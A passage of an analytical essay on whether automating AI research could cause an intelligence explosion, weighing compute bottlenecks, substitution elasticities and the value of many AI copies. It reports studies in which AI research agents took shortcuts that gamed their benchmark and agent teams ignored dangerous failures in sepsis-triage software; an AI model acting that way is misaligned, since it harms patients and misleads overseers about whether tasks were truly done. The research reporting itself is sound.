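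On that last point he cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than as good as its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast, which is more than the 5.7-fold ceiling that is supposed to hold for an unlimited number of researchers of any ability. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but anyone who believes them has to reject either a σ of 0.7 or the equal weights.

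The weights deserve more attention than Davidson gives them. He says the weight a matters less than ρ and sets it at 0.5 throughout. With ρ still at −0.4, lowering a to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 5.7 to 20, and raising a to 0.7 lowers it to 2.4. Outsiders do not know how much the leading laboratories' progress depends on one more experiment compared with one more researcher, so even a precise estimate of σ would leave the ceiling uncertain. Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate σ for AI research itself in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four laboratories between 2014 and 2024.

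Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that the choice within this range matters little until research labour has grown about 100,000-fold. It seems to matter sooner, since in the table a thousandfold increase in labour raises effort 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0. His forecast with Houlden assumed a ρ of 0. Its initial speed-up of about 15 falls to about 7.5 if ρ is −0.2 and 4.3 if ρ is −0.4, which could change the forecast's conclusions.

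Davidson accepts that his earlier assumption was probably a bit too generous. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks.

### Fixed and growing stocks of compute

All of this arithmetic holds K constant. Arguments about AI progress often switch between the case where K is fixed and the case where companies keep buying chips, and different inputs are scarce in each.

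With a fixed stock of chips, the dispute is whether better software yields more experiments as well as more AI researchers. If doubling software efficiency doubles the number of useful experiments the chips can run, then K and L in effect grow together, F doubles too, and the ceiling keeps rising. Eth and Davidson's example of training GPT-3 on a laptop is an argument for this. But if useful experiments must be a certain fraction of the size of the largest models, and those models always use all the available chips, then better software does not increase the number of useful experiments, so experiment compute is the scarce input and the ceiling applies in full.

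When the stock of chips grows, a laboratory can add researchers and experiments at the same time. The ceiling rises in proportion to K. In a laboratory that already has more AI researchers than it can use, research effort grows exactly as fast as experiment compute, and the balance between effort and difficulty from the discovery equation gives

g_A = r × g_K

where g_K is the growth rate of experiment compute. If r is 1 and compute grows 2.5-fold a year, software efficiency also grows 2.5-fold a year. That would be very fast by the standards of any other industry, and it could go on for as long as the chips kept coming, but it would not accelerate. For progress to accelerate without better use of labour, the supply of compute has to grow at an increasing rate.

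Growth in AI computing capacity does not seem to be speeding up at present. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its research, the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and might only reflect a pause between generations of chips.

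An individual company's computing power can grow faster than the world's total, partly because the company can take a larger share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and thinks that Anthropic's is probably growing faster still. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI compute in 2025, so taking all the rest would increase their compute only three- to fivefold. After that, it could grow no faster than the industry's total. They also need chips to serve customers, whose demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply.

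Factories and power stations limit how fast that supply can grow. By January 2026 the world's AI chips could draw about as much power as New York State uses at its peak, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. AI researchers could design better chips and better factories, but someone would still have to build the factories, install the machines and connect the power. Thorstad lists mining, plant construction, capital equipment and energy among the steps that one cannot expect to become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

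Davidson's group at Forethought agrees that these steps take time but thinks that they belong to separate feedback loops. AI improves software in one loop, improves chip technology in another, and helps to produce more chips in a third. The group gives a chance of about 50 per cent that the software loop alone would sustain acceleration, 65 per cent for chip technology and 80 per cent for chip production. These figures are judgements based on qualitative reasons. On this view, chip production is the slowest loop to get going but the most likely to keep accelerating, since every chip factory adds to the supply whether or not ideas get harder to find.

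Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, combine loops of this kind in one economic model. Discoveries in one research sector help the others, and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all of software research and 5 per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not change the result as long as tasks are automated fast enough. A sceptic can accept the model but doubt that this will happen, because the remaining tasks are likely to be the hardest to automate.

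Research also needs people and data, which more chips do not supply. People may have to decide which results to trust or approve a very expensive training run, and data can run short. *State of play of AI progress*, an essay in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, argues that progress depends on examining data, building intuition and starting large training runs on a hunch. Its author had worked on the language model Tülu 3 and found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics. The essay calls this "a lucky find", and no measure of progress would have led the team to it. This is a single anecdote, and a million researchers might make many more such discoveries by chance, but they would need compute to run the experiments.

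The remaining limit is elapsed time, because a laboratory has to train each new system before that system can help with the next one. Ord shows that if the time per generation stays fixed, software efficiency cannot become infinite in finite time, however much each system improves on the last. It could still grow faster than any exponential curve. But a three-month training run would allow only four generations a year, and extra chips would shorten the run only as far as its calculations can run in parallel.

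### Thorstad's objections and a weaker hypothesis

Thorstad argues against the singularity hypothesis. In his version, AI systems improve their own general intelligence at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI might come to match human intelligence, but objects to the growth that is supposed to follow.

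He first argues that the burden of proof is on those who predict accelerating growth over many factors of ten, because the claim is extraordinary and past growth is a poor reason to believe it. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model extrapolated the trend to an infinite population in 2026. The actual population in 2026 is a little over 8 billion.

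Besides bottlenecks and physical limits, Thorstad relies on ideas getting harder to find. Drug companies obtained more than 40 approved drugs for every billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Thorstad argues that AI researchers would face the same decline because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them. This is right, but β already accounts for the decline, and the AI workforce might grow fast enough to offset it, because advances in AI could enlarge that workforce in a way that new drugs could not enlarge the workforce of drug companies.

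Thorstad's last objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers improve. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein structure prediction, exponential increases in compute have brought roughly linear gains in performance. The best chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. The argument depends on the choice of scale. Chess performance, for example, is measured by Elo rating, and every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The objection is also weaker against a model that counts workers, because the number of AI researchers can double without any of them becoming more intelligent. It matters when proponents assume that better training makes each copy worth several of its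 predecessors, which is how some of them get their higher values of r.

In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Davidson and the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini answer critics such as Thorstad by separating a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one. The strong version makes ambitious assumptions about growth, like those Thorstad attacks. Davidson and Kirk-Giannini defend these assumptions with evidence from machine learning and a mathematical model. They also argue that safety concerns do not depend on them, because the weak version needs only a more modest period of rapid progress and is easier to support and nearly as worrying.

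This is a good answer to the burden-of-proof objection, since Eth and Davidson's thirtyfold improvement in a year, with r at only 0.7, would be alarming even without infinite growth. It is a weaker answer to bottlenecks, because a low enough ceiling rules out modest explosions too. A ceiling of 5.7 would narrowly prevent the sixfold pace of software progress that Davidson and Houlden need to fit three years of AI progress into one, but a ceiling of 32 would not.

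### Where the two sides part

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, with human and organisational change setting the pace at which society feels the effects. They reject both the idea that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to keep existing institutions as they are. If AI speeds up drug discovery, for instance, clinical trials will still take years unless regulators find a faster way to test the drugs. That bottleneck limits how much patients benefit from discoveries, but not how fast a laboratory improves its software, so someone could accept it and still expect a software intelligence explosion.

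They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most tests of AI's ability to do research use the first kind, so if the gap persists, a headcount based on those tests overstates the workforce.

The two sides disagree first about how much each extra copy adds, including whether the millionth copy of one model adds anything that the first thousand did not. Proponents expect better software to cut the cost of experiments as fast as it cuts the cost of researchers, while sceptics expect the useful experiments to stay expensive. They also disagree about how short one turn of the loop can become when some steps have to follow others. By Amdahl's law, if people must do even 1 per cent of the work at their present speed, research cannot go more than a hundred times faster. And if further progress depends on data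 that only the outside world can supply, even a large number of AI researchers would have to wait for it.

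## Whether one more copy is worth one more researcher

Every headcount of AI researchers uses the formula L = ZA/c, which gives the ten-millionth copy of a model the same weight as the first. A company that hired ten million people would not expect the last to contribute as much as the first, partly because the later hires would be less able. Copies of one model are equally able, but they share the same training, and so the same habits and gaps in knowledge.

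### Copying one engineer

In an online discussion of *Rebooting the Singularity*, a commenter objected to the paper's assumption that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to the available chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software. The commenter wrote that each person a laboratory hires brings different ideas and training, whereas every copy of an AI is a clone. The commenter added that a model's answers do not become twice as good when it thinks or trains for twice as long. According to OpenAI's results, accuracy rises in equal steps only when compute grows exponentially.

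One of the paper's authors replied that accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison, because a company would use its copies for many tasks at once. The author then proposed a thought experiment in which a top laboratory can either duplicate Ava, a talented machine-learning researcher, as often as it likes or hire the same number of extra engineers. The duplicates start without new ideas or training, but engineers retrain and think of new things all the time, so the duplicates could too. The extra hires come from a limited pool of talent, so their average ability falls as the laboratory hires more of them. The author accepted that proportionality is not true by definition but was confident that it holds approximately for an AI as flexible as a human researcher.

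The commenter agreed that a few Avas would raise output roughly in proportion to their number. But a company staffed only by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots, and scientific progress has often come from fierce disagreement between people who think differently.

Ava's defender has a good point that human data could understate λ for copies. Suppose a field grows from 1,000 people to 10,000 and its pace rises only fivefold, which gives a λ of about 0.7. Some of the shortfall comes from duplicated work, and some from the newcomers being less able than the people already there. Copies would avoid the second loss. But a copy can add more than the next available hire and still add much less than the original did. If the thousandth hire adds a tenth of what Ava added and a thousandth Ava adds a fifth, the copy adds twice as much as the hire, but output is still far from proportional to the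 number of copies.

The commenter identifies a loss that a varied human team would suffer less, but doesn't estimate its size. The reply also depends on the copies diverging. Human duplicates of Ava would diverge within weeks, as they worked on different projects and remembered what happened. Today's language models generally don't update their weights while they run, so whatever a copy learns on a project exists only in its notes and in the text it is currently working from.

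### How alike the copies are

Two copies of a model with identical instructions do not write identical text, because a language model picks each token partly at random. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, measured how much that variety helps by having groups of identical agents answer questions by majority vote, using three small language models and seven sets of questions. Accuracy rose with the first few agents and then levelled off. Two agents that differed in their model, instructions or tools could match or beat 16 identical ones.

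In one test, every group used the same three models, and only the persona differed. A persona is the part of the prompt that describes who the model should act as. The table shows the percentage of correct answers by majority vote on ARC, a set of school science questions, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Agents | ARC, one persona | ARC, different personas | GSM8K, one persona | GSM8K, different personas |
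|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 81.8 | 86.5 | 87.3 |
| 4 | 79.4 | 85.7 | 84.9 | 88.1 |
| 8 | 84.1 | 86.5 | 90.5 | 93.7 |
| 12 | 85.7 | 89.7 | 86.5 | 90.5 |
| 16 | 84.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 | 92.1 |

On ARC, four agents with different personas scored slightly higher than 16 with the same persona. Scores fluctuate as the groups grow, so a gap of two or three points in any single row could be noise, but varied personas scored higher in all ten comparisons.

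Yang and colleagues explain the levelling off by counting "effective channels", K, instead of agents. (This K is unrelated to experiment compute.) Agents that reason in nearly the same way count as one channel, so extra copies hardly raise K. If each new channel has a probability α of finding evidence that the others missed, at most (1−α)^K of the initial uncertainty remains after K channels. With α at 0.3, at most 49 per cent remains after two channels and about 3 per cent after ten.

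This supports the commenter only for the kind of work that Ava's defender set aside. When 16 copies vote on one sum, most add nothing, but no effort is wasted when each copy does a different sum. AI research includes plenty of work that a laboratory can divide up this way, such as fixing a thousand unrelated bugs, but it also includes searches for a better method, where every copy may think of the same idea first.

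In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. A score of 0 means the strong model ends up no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents, which could read each other's findings and code, reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000.

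Wen and colleagues ran the team with and without assigning each agent its own research direction, and sorted every proposal into one of 11 families of methods. Without assigned directions, the agents soon settled on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. With assigned directions, they stayed spread out across the families, improved much faster and finished with a higher score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, a summary of the same project, the directions were deliberately vague. For example, one agent was told to use tools for looking inside models, and another to think about giving some training examples more weight.

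A sentence or so of instruction per agent therefore removed much of the crowding. But people chose the directions for those nine agents, which would be impossible for nine million. An AI could hand out the work instead, as in *Stateless Language Agents* (2026), where one agent advises a group of workers that run in parallel. When the experimenters removed the adviser's assignments, the workers repeatedly built the same feature, and average progress fell in every comparison. Letting workers see more than the material for their own task did more than ten times as much harm over a full run as over an extension of 100 million tokens, so short tests may understate the damage from organising copies badly.

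Assignments keep copies from duplicating work, but they cannot produce ideas the model would never have, and if the adviser is another copy, its list of directions has the same gaps. The agents that Wen and colleagues studied also shared a tendency to take shortcuts. On a set of mathematics problems, they discovered that the most common answer was often correct, which does not show how to train on a weak teacher's labels. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best ideas on Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance, although they suspect their own set-up was partly responsible. A score of 0.97 on one dataset therefore overstates what the agents discovered. Both versions of the experiment also used nine agents, so comparing them shows the value of variety but not the value of adding a ninth copy.

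Copies can remain usefully different even without assignments. *AgentFugue* (2026) tested teams of one to eight copies of one model, which shared a store of findings while answering questions that required long web searches. The average copy got better as the team grew to about five and then stopped improving. But the gap between the best and worst copies stayed wide, and every method of combining their answers kept improving as the team grew. Each copy also needed fewer searches because it could use the others' findings.

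The evidence that variety helps is mixed. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six AI research agents on 18 machine-learning problems, including privacy, fairness and learning from little data. Agents that chose a direction early and explored it closely tended to do better, while neither compute nor the diversity of solutions was associated with better results. The six agents differed in many ways, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison in which only diversity changes. The paper also reports that always building on the best result so far tended to work when improvements were plentiful, while broader searches tended to work when they were scarce. If improvements become scarce as software gets better, the similarity of copies would hold a laboratory back more later than it does now.

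### Adding agents to a research team

*AutoScientists* (2026) describes teams of AI agents that organise themselves to run long series of scientific experiments, and varies the size of the team. Adding agents did not reliably improve results. On one task, SPIKE-SARS2, the two smallest teams beat the standard team of nine, and the largest never came first. The paper recommends using only enough agents to keep the available experiment hardware busy. Under that rule, the number of researchers worth running depends on experiment compute, not inference compute.

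In another test, the team stayed the same size and ran its experiments on one, two or four graphics chips. Adding chips sped up the work less than proportionally, because each experiment took only a few minutes of training and the agents' thinking and file handling took as long as before.

In *AIRA_2* (2026), an automated machine-learning researcher got better results from eight chips than from one, even with the same total chip-hours, which is more than the headcount formula predicts. Several workers could try different changes to the same solution at once, which kept the search from getting stuck on a mediocre answer. The advantage depended on workers building on each other's solutions, and the extra chips were much less useful when eight workers each started from scratch with no shared memory.

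Research with robots gives similar results. In *ENPIRE* (2026), each coding agent controls its own physical robot, tests its own idea for teaching the robot a task and copies successful methods from the other agents. Adding more pairs of agents and robots sharply reduced the time needed to find a method that worked. But because each new agent came with a robot, the capacity to run experiments grew as fast as the number of researchers. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of researchers would grow while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

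How a team divides its work matters as well as its size. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (2026) compares a single agent with two kinds of team on machine-learning problems, all with the same limits on computing time. In one kind, agents explore separately and combine their results at the end. In the other, specialists pass work to one another before running anything. The specialists broke down more often because several agents were writing the same code, but with more computing time they could complete complicated redesigns.

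A team of copies can also show worse judgement than one copy alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. One task was to write software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no software could do both.

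With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was about 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for the next two most capable models and at most five for the two weakest. On another task, however, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to check the whole system for dangerous failures. When they found one outside their own part of the work, they were more likely to ignore it or treat it as somebody else's job. Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was making one agent responsible for safety and having the manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work.

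Srinivasan and colleagues measured safety, not research output. Safety conflicted with saving money, so a team that missed more cases also spent less. The result therefore does not show that nine agents got less done than one. It does show that nine agents sharing a job can fail to do something that one agent would do unprompted. In AI research, checking whether a surprising result is an error could be one such task. A laboratory can assign copies to check results, but L = ZA/c counts those copies as if they were making discoveries.

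In the tests with available numbers, these experiments used teams of at most 16 agents, whereas the forecasts involve millions. The experiments show that a handful of copies can be worth about as many researchers, or more, if someone organises them well and gives them experiments to run. They are poor evidence about the value of the millionth copy, because a loss too small to notice among nine agents could become very large among a million.

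### Many ordinary researchers and one exceptional one

Even if every copy counted as a full researcher, the total would leave out how good the researchers are. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Karthik Tadepalli objects that the standard model measures all research labour on one scale, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The model implies, for example, that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The model also implies that enough copies of a weak AI could replace a much better one.

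Chan and colleagues separate two kinds of software progress. If better software halves the compute needed to run a model, a company that could run a million copies can now run two million. If it instead reduces the compute needed for training, the company can train a better model but still runs about a million copies, or fewer if the new model is larger. Only the first kind directly increases the number of workers. The second fits the equation only under their questionable assumption that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the workforce.

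Chan and colleagues suggest that no number of mediocre researchers may be able to replace one genius, which is almost the same premise as Tadepalli's. They take this as a reason to think the returns to research are higher than usually estimated, because a better model would then be worth more than any number of copies of the old one. If numbers cannot make up for ability, running models more efficiently is worth less than the headcount suggests, and training better models is worth more. So rejecting the headcount for Tadepalli's reason gives no particular reason to expect slow progress. Tadepalli's own model requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough.

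Most of the models describe the first kind. Ord explains that treating A as computational efficiency lets economists avoid the very hard problem of measuring intelligence. He treats the resulting "labour explosion" as a rough lower bound, which is reasonable as long as each copy is worth a full researcher. If later copies add much less than earlier ones, an actual labour explosion would be slower than the modelled one, and the bound would no longer hold.

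Cunningham and colleagues try to cover both kinds of progress with one formula:

effective AI labour = C^γ × Z

C is the model's capability, Z is inference compute, and γ determines how much a better model is worth compared with more copies. The range given for γ is about 0.15 to 0.3. This γ is an exponent on capability, whereas the γ of around 1 in Epoch AI's formula Z × T^γ is an exponent on training compute, T.

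The value of γ depends on how one measures capability, so a value as low as 0.15 does not necessarily show that better models hardly matter. Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score, and they set C equal to e raised to that score. One extra point therefore multiplies C by about 2.7, which multiplies effective labour by 1.16 to 1.35 if γ is between 0.15 and 0.3. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so by this formula switching to it would be equivalent to running 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the older model.

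Cunningham and colleagues estimate that C rises with the 6.5th power of training efficiency, so effective labour rises with the power 6.5 × γ, which is between about 1 and 2. Doubling training efficiency is then equivalent to having between two and four times as many researchers. Chan and colleagues assume the lower figure, and Davidson and Houlden estimate the upper one. The agreement doesn't independently support either figure, because Cunningham and colleagues obtained their γ by dividing estimates from two separate studies, and multiplying by 6.5 largely undoes the division. They warn that the two studies used different tasks and different generations of models, and that the figures are out of date.

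The formula also implies that enough copies of a weaker model can always replace a stronger one, which is the feature Tadepalli objects to. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Over 16 points, effective labour per unit of compute rises by a factor of 11 if γ is 0.15 and about 120 if γ is 0.3. So if the two models need the same compute to run and γ is 0.3, 120 copies of the older one should always be able to do the work of one copy of the newer one. That may be true of writing many short, easily checked pieces of code, where a weaker model can make many attempts and keep the best. It is hard to believe of a debugging problem that the older model cannot solve at all. The formula is probably a fair guide to small differences in ability and a bad one to large differences, which matter most in an intelligence explosion.

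Cunningham and colleagues call the effect of AI capabilities on research the hardest part of their model to measure. They suggest estimating part of it from laboratories' budgets. If a laboratory divides its money sensibly, the share it spends on running AI researchers shows how much it would gain from slightly more of them. If that share were 10 per cent, 1 per cent more AI researchers would raise total research effort by about 0.1 per cent, because people and experiments account for the rest. The actual share is unknown.

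### Fewer experts at a higher price

Companies can also improve a model's work by using more inference compute, which lets the model think for longer or make more attempts. The first system that matches top researchers may do so only by using a great deal of compute on each task, a possibility that Eth and Davidson also raised. If so, the initial number of expert-level AI copies could be much smaller than the usual estimates of millions.

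A calculation that has circulated on AI forums since about the end of 2024 estimates how many AI researchers a company could afford to run. It starts from the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, or $570,000 an hour, and assumes that spending triples every year, reaching about $15 million an hour after three years. An expert costs about $300 an hour, and the calculation assumes that the first AI to match one will cost ten times as much, so the company could run 5,000 at a time. Because an AI works around the clock, each works about four times as many hours as a person, which makes 20,000 researcher-equivalents. This is a thousandth of Chan and colleagues' central figure of 20 million and only about twice the number of people who work at the frontier laboratories.

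The company might also choose to run these systems only sparingly. If a cheaper setting gives work that is nearly as good, a larger number of slightly weaker AI researchers could discover more for the same money. That depends on the trade-off between numbers and ability that Tadepalli and Cunningham and colleagues are trying to capture. A laboratory would probably use both, with a few expensive systems deciding what to try and many cheap ones carrying out the work.

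The small headcount would not last long if costs kept falling at close to their recent rate. The calculation assumes that efficiency improves fiftyfold in a year, partly because AI would already be speeding up research, which turns the 20,000 into a million. The person who made the calculation accepted that the phase of scarce experts might last three months or less. Even a short phase matters, because the discovery equation starts from the number of researchers on the first day. With λ at 0.5, starting with 20,000 researchers instead of 20 million makes the first discoveries come about 32 times more slowly. Once costs fell, the company could pay the old price for systems well beyond any human expert, and counting researcher-equivalents would miss much of that gain.

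A single count also poorly describes an AI with uneven abilities, because the number of researchers that a stock of chips can supply then depends on the part of the research. An AI that is excellent at running many experiments quickly but bad at deep conceptual work could replace thousands of people in one part of research and nobody in another. If the AI is at least as good as the best people at everything, the count is safe as a minimum, because the company could put a copy in any job.

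## Whether research needs more compute for experiments

An AI that matched the best human researcher at everything would still have to test its ideas, because theory rarely predicts how much a change in training will improve a large language model. With enough software progress, a company with a fixed stock of chips could run a thousand times as many AI researchers. Whether it could also run a thousand times as many useful experiments depends on how large each experiment has to be.

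### Why a small trial may not be enough

Researchers already test most ideas on small models. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current and former employees of leading AI companies, who said that coding time usually limits these experiments. AI researchers who could write the code in moments would therefore run many more. But one interviewee warned that some techniques fail on small models and work on large ones. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people have rated highly, might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, although it works with GPT-3 and GPT-4. A company that tried it only on small models might therefore have abandoned it.

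A technique can also do well in a small trial and badly in a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites research in which filtering low-quality text out of the training data helped when compute was scarce. The benefit shrank as compute grew, until it was better not to filter at all.

Suppose a reliable trial needs 1 per cent of the compute of the largest training run. If a company makes its largest run ten times bigger, every trial also needs ten times as much compute, so the company can run no more trials with ten times as many chips than it could before.

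### When scarce experiments stop an explosion

Whitfill and Wu put both inputs into the discovery equation:

dA/dt = δ F(K, L)^λ A^(1−β)

F is the constant-elasticity formula, which combines experiment compute K and research labour L. Labour is the human staff plus the AI copies, which number ZA/c. Whitfill and Wu ask when the growth rate of software efficiency would keep rising without limit if everything else stayed fixed, and the answer depends on σ.

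| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion | In words |
|---|---|---|
| σ below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |
| σ equal to 1 | (1−a)r > 1 | Returns to research exceed 1 even after multiplying by labour's weight |
| σ above 1 | r > 1 | The headcount model's own condition |

When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so growth can keep accelerating only if each idea makes the next one easier to find. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. When σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but doubling labour multiplies research effort by only 2^(1−a), where a is the weight on experiments. When σ is above 1, labour can replace experiments so well that the condition for an explosion no longer depends on the shortage of chips.

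Whether σ is above or below 1 matters less over a few years than in the long run. With σ at 0.83 and equal weights, a millionfold increase in labour still speeds up research 24-fold, which most people would call an explosion even though it would eventually run out.

These conditions also assume that better software increases the number of AI researchers but not the number of experiments. If it increases both in proportion, K becomes AK, and the condition for an explosion is r > 1 for any σ, even if researchers and experiments are perfect complements.

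Whitfill and Wu's alternative version removes this escape. It replaces K with the number of near-frontier experiments,

E = xK/T

where T is training compute and x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small trials. If a trial a thousandth of the size of the largest run gives a reliable answer, x is 1,000. Better software stretches the compute in a trial and the compute in the largest run by the same factor, so A cancels and E stays constant. A company could still get more experiments by refusing to make its best model any more capable and using the software gains to make trials cheaper. It would then have a growing number of AI researchers who were no cleverer than before.

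### Two opposite estimates

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu look at how companies responded to prices. A company that wants a given amount of research for the least money will choose its mix of inputs so that

ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p)

where w is the cost of an employee and p is the price of compute. If compute per employee rises steeply when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, σ is high. In the near-frontier version, the price of an experiment also depends on the size of the largest training runs, which adds a term:

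ln(K/L) = constant + σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T

The data cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. The regressions use 27 observations, one per company per year, although the stated years add up to 25. Staff numbers come from a commercial database that does not separate researchers from other employees. Wages come from company accounts, job advertisements and salary websites. The price of compute is the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

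| Version of the test | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Using local pay levels to predict wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

When compute is measured in raw terms, each 1 per cent fall in its price relative to wages goes with about 2.6 per cent more compute per employee, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. When compute is measured in near-frontier experiments, the two look like strong complements, with an estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the standard error is 0.18, so the estimate is compatible with zero, where extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

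Both results come from the same history. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, which implies that compute is a good substitute for staff. But near-frontier experiments became more expensive, because training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper. Companies spent a growing share of their money on those experiments too, even as the price rose, which implies that they are hard to replace with staff.

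Whitfill and Wu describe all these tests as giving qualitatively similar results, but in the last row the raw-compute estimate of σ falls below 1, to 0.89. That row counts better software as a further fall in the price of compute, assuming that software efficiency doubles every eight months. The standard error is 0.10, so σ could easily be 1. With equal weights, a σ of 0.89 would limit progress to about 330 times today's pace. But if better software makes experiments cheaper, as the adjustment assumes, that ceiling would not hold, because better software would raise both inputs together and σ would no longer decide whether progress explodes.

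### The missing data on research compute

The near-frontier estimate has a more serious fault. Whitfill and Wu had no data on how much compute each company used for research, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI had spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They then set K equal to T/3 for every company in every year.

Putting T/3 in place of K gives ln T − ln 3 − ln L on the left side of the near-frontier equation, with ln T on the right as well. Collecting the terms leaves an equation for staff numbers:

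ln L = constant − σ ln(w/p) + σ ln T

The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows only that, at a given level of training compute, companies had slightly more staff when wages were higher relative to the price of compute, and it provides no evidence about experiments. The regression explains 98 per cent of the variation, but this is unsurprising because the same quantity is on both sides of the equation.

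Whitfill and Wu acknowledge in a footnote that they are in effect holding the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and that this estimate "could be badly wrong". Their result also does not fit this assumption. If companies needed staff and experiments in fixed proportions, and the number of experiments never changed, they would have had no reason to hire more staff, but AI companies have been hiring rapidly.

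The raw-compute estimate does not have this fault, because a constant ratio of research to training compute affects only the constant term. The estimate would be wrong if the ratio changed. Companies may also have bought more compute because they learned that larger models work better, and would have bought it even at a higher price. In that case, the estimate of 2.58 is too high.

Evidence suggests that the ratio is neither a third nor constant. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports that only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released. The other 90 per cent paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and unreleased models. If all of that counts as research, research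 compute was about nine times training compute.

The figure of a third seems to come from OpenAI's labels, under which it spent $3 billion on "training" and $1 billion on "research". Nobody outside the company knows how it separates the two, and the $1 billion was only part of a cost spread over several years. Epoch AI therefore adds the two amounts. Its total is based on investor documents from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year are projections.

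Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, which published their spending when they went public. Final training runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of spending on research and development compute at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than large training runs do, so their share of the calculations is probably lower than their share of the spending.

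The ratio of research compute to training compute can also change quickly. Epoch AI found that GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI's stock of compute had more than doubled in a year. Someone who estimated OpenAI's research compute as a third of its training compute would conclude that its research compute had shrunk.

Even forecasters who predict very fast progress expect experiments to use a lot of compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* has a leading company using 35 per cent of its compute for experiments, 20 per cent to produce training data and only 5 to 10 per cent to run the AI researchers. Experiments therefore use 3.5 to 7 times as much compute as the researchers.

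### The comparison with factories and the replies to it

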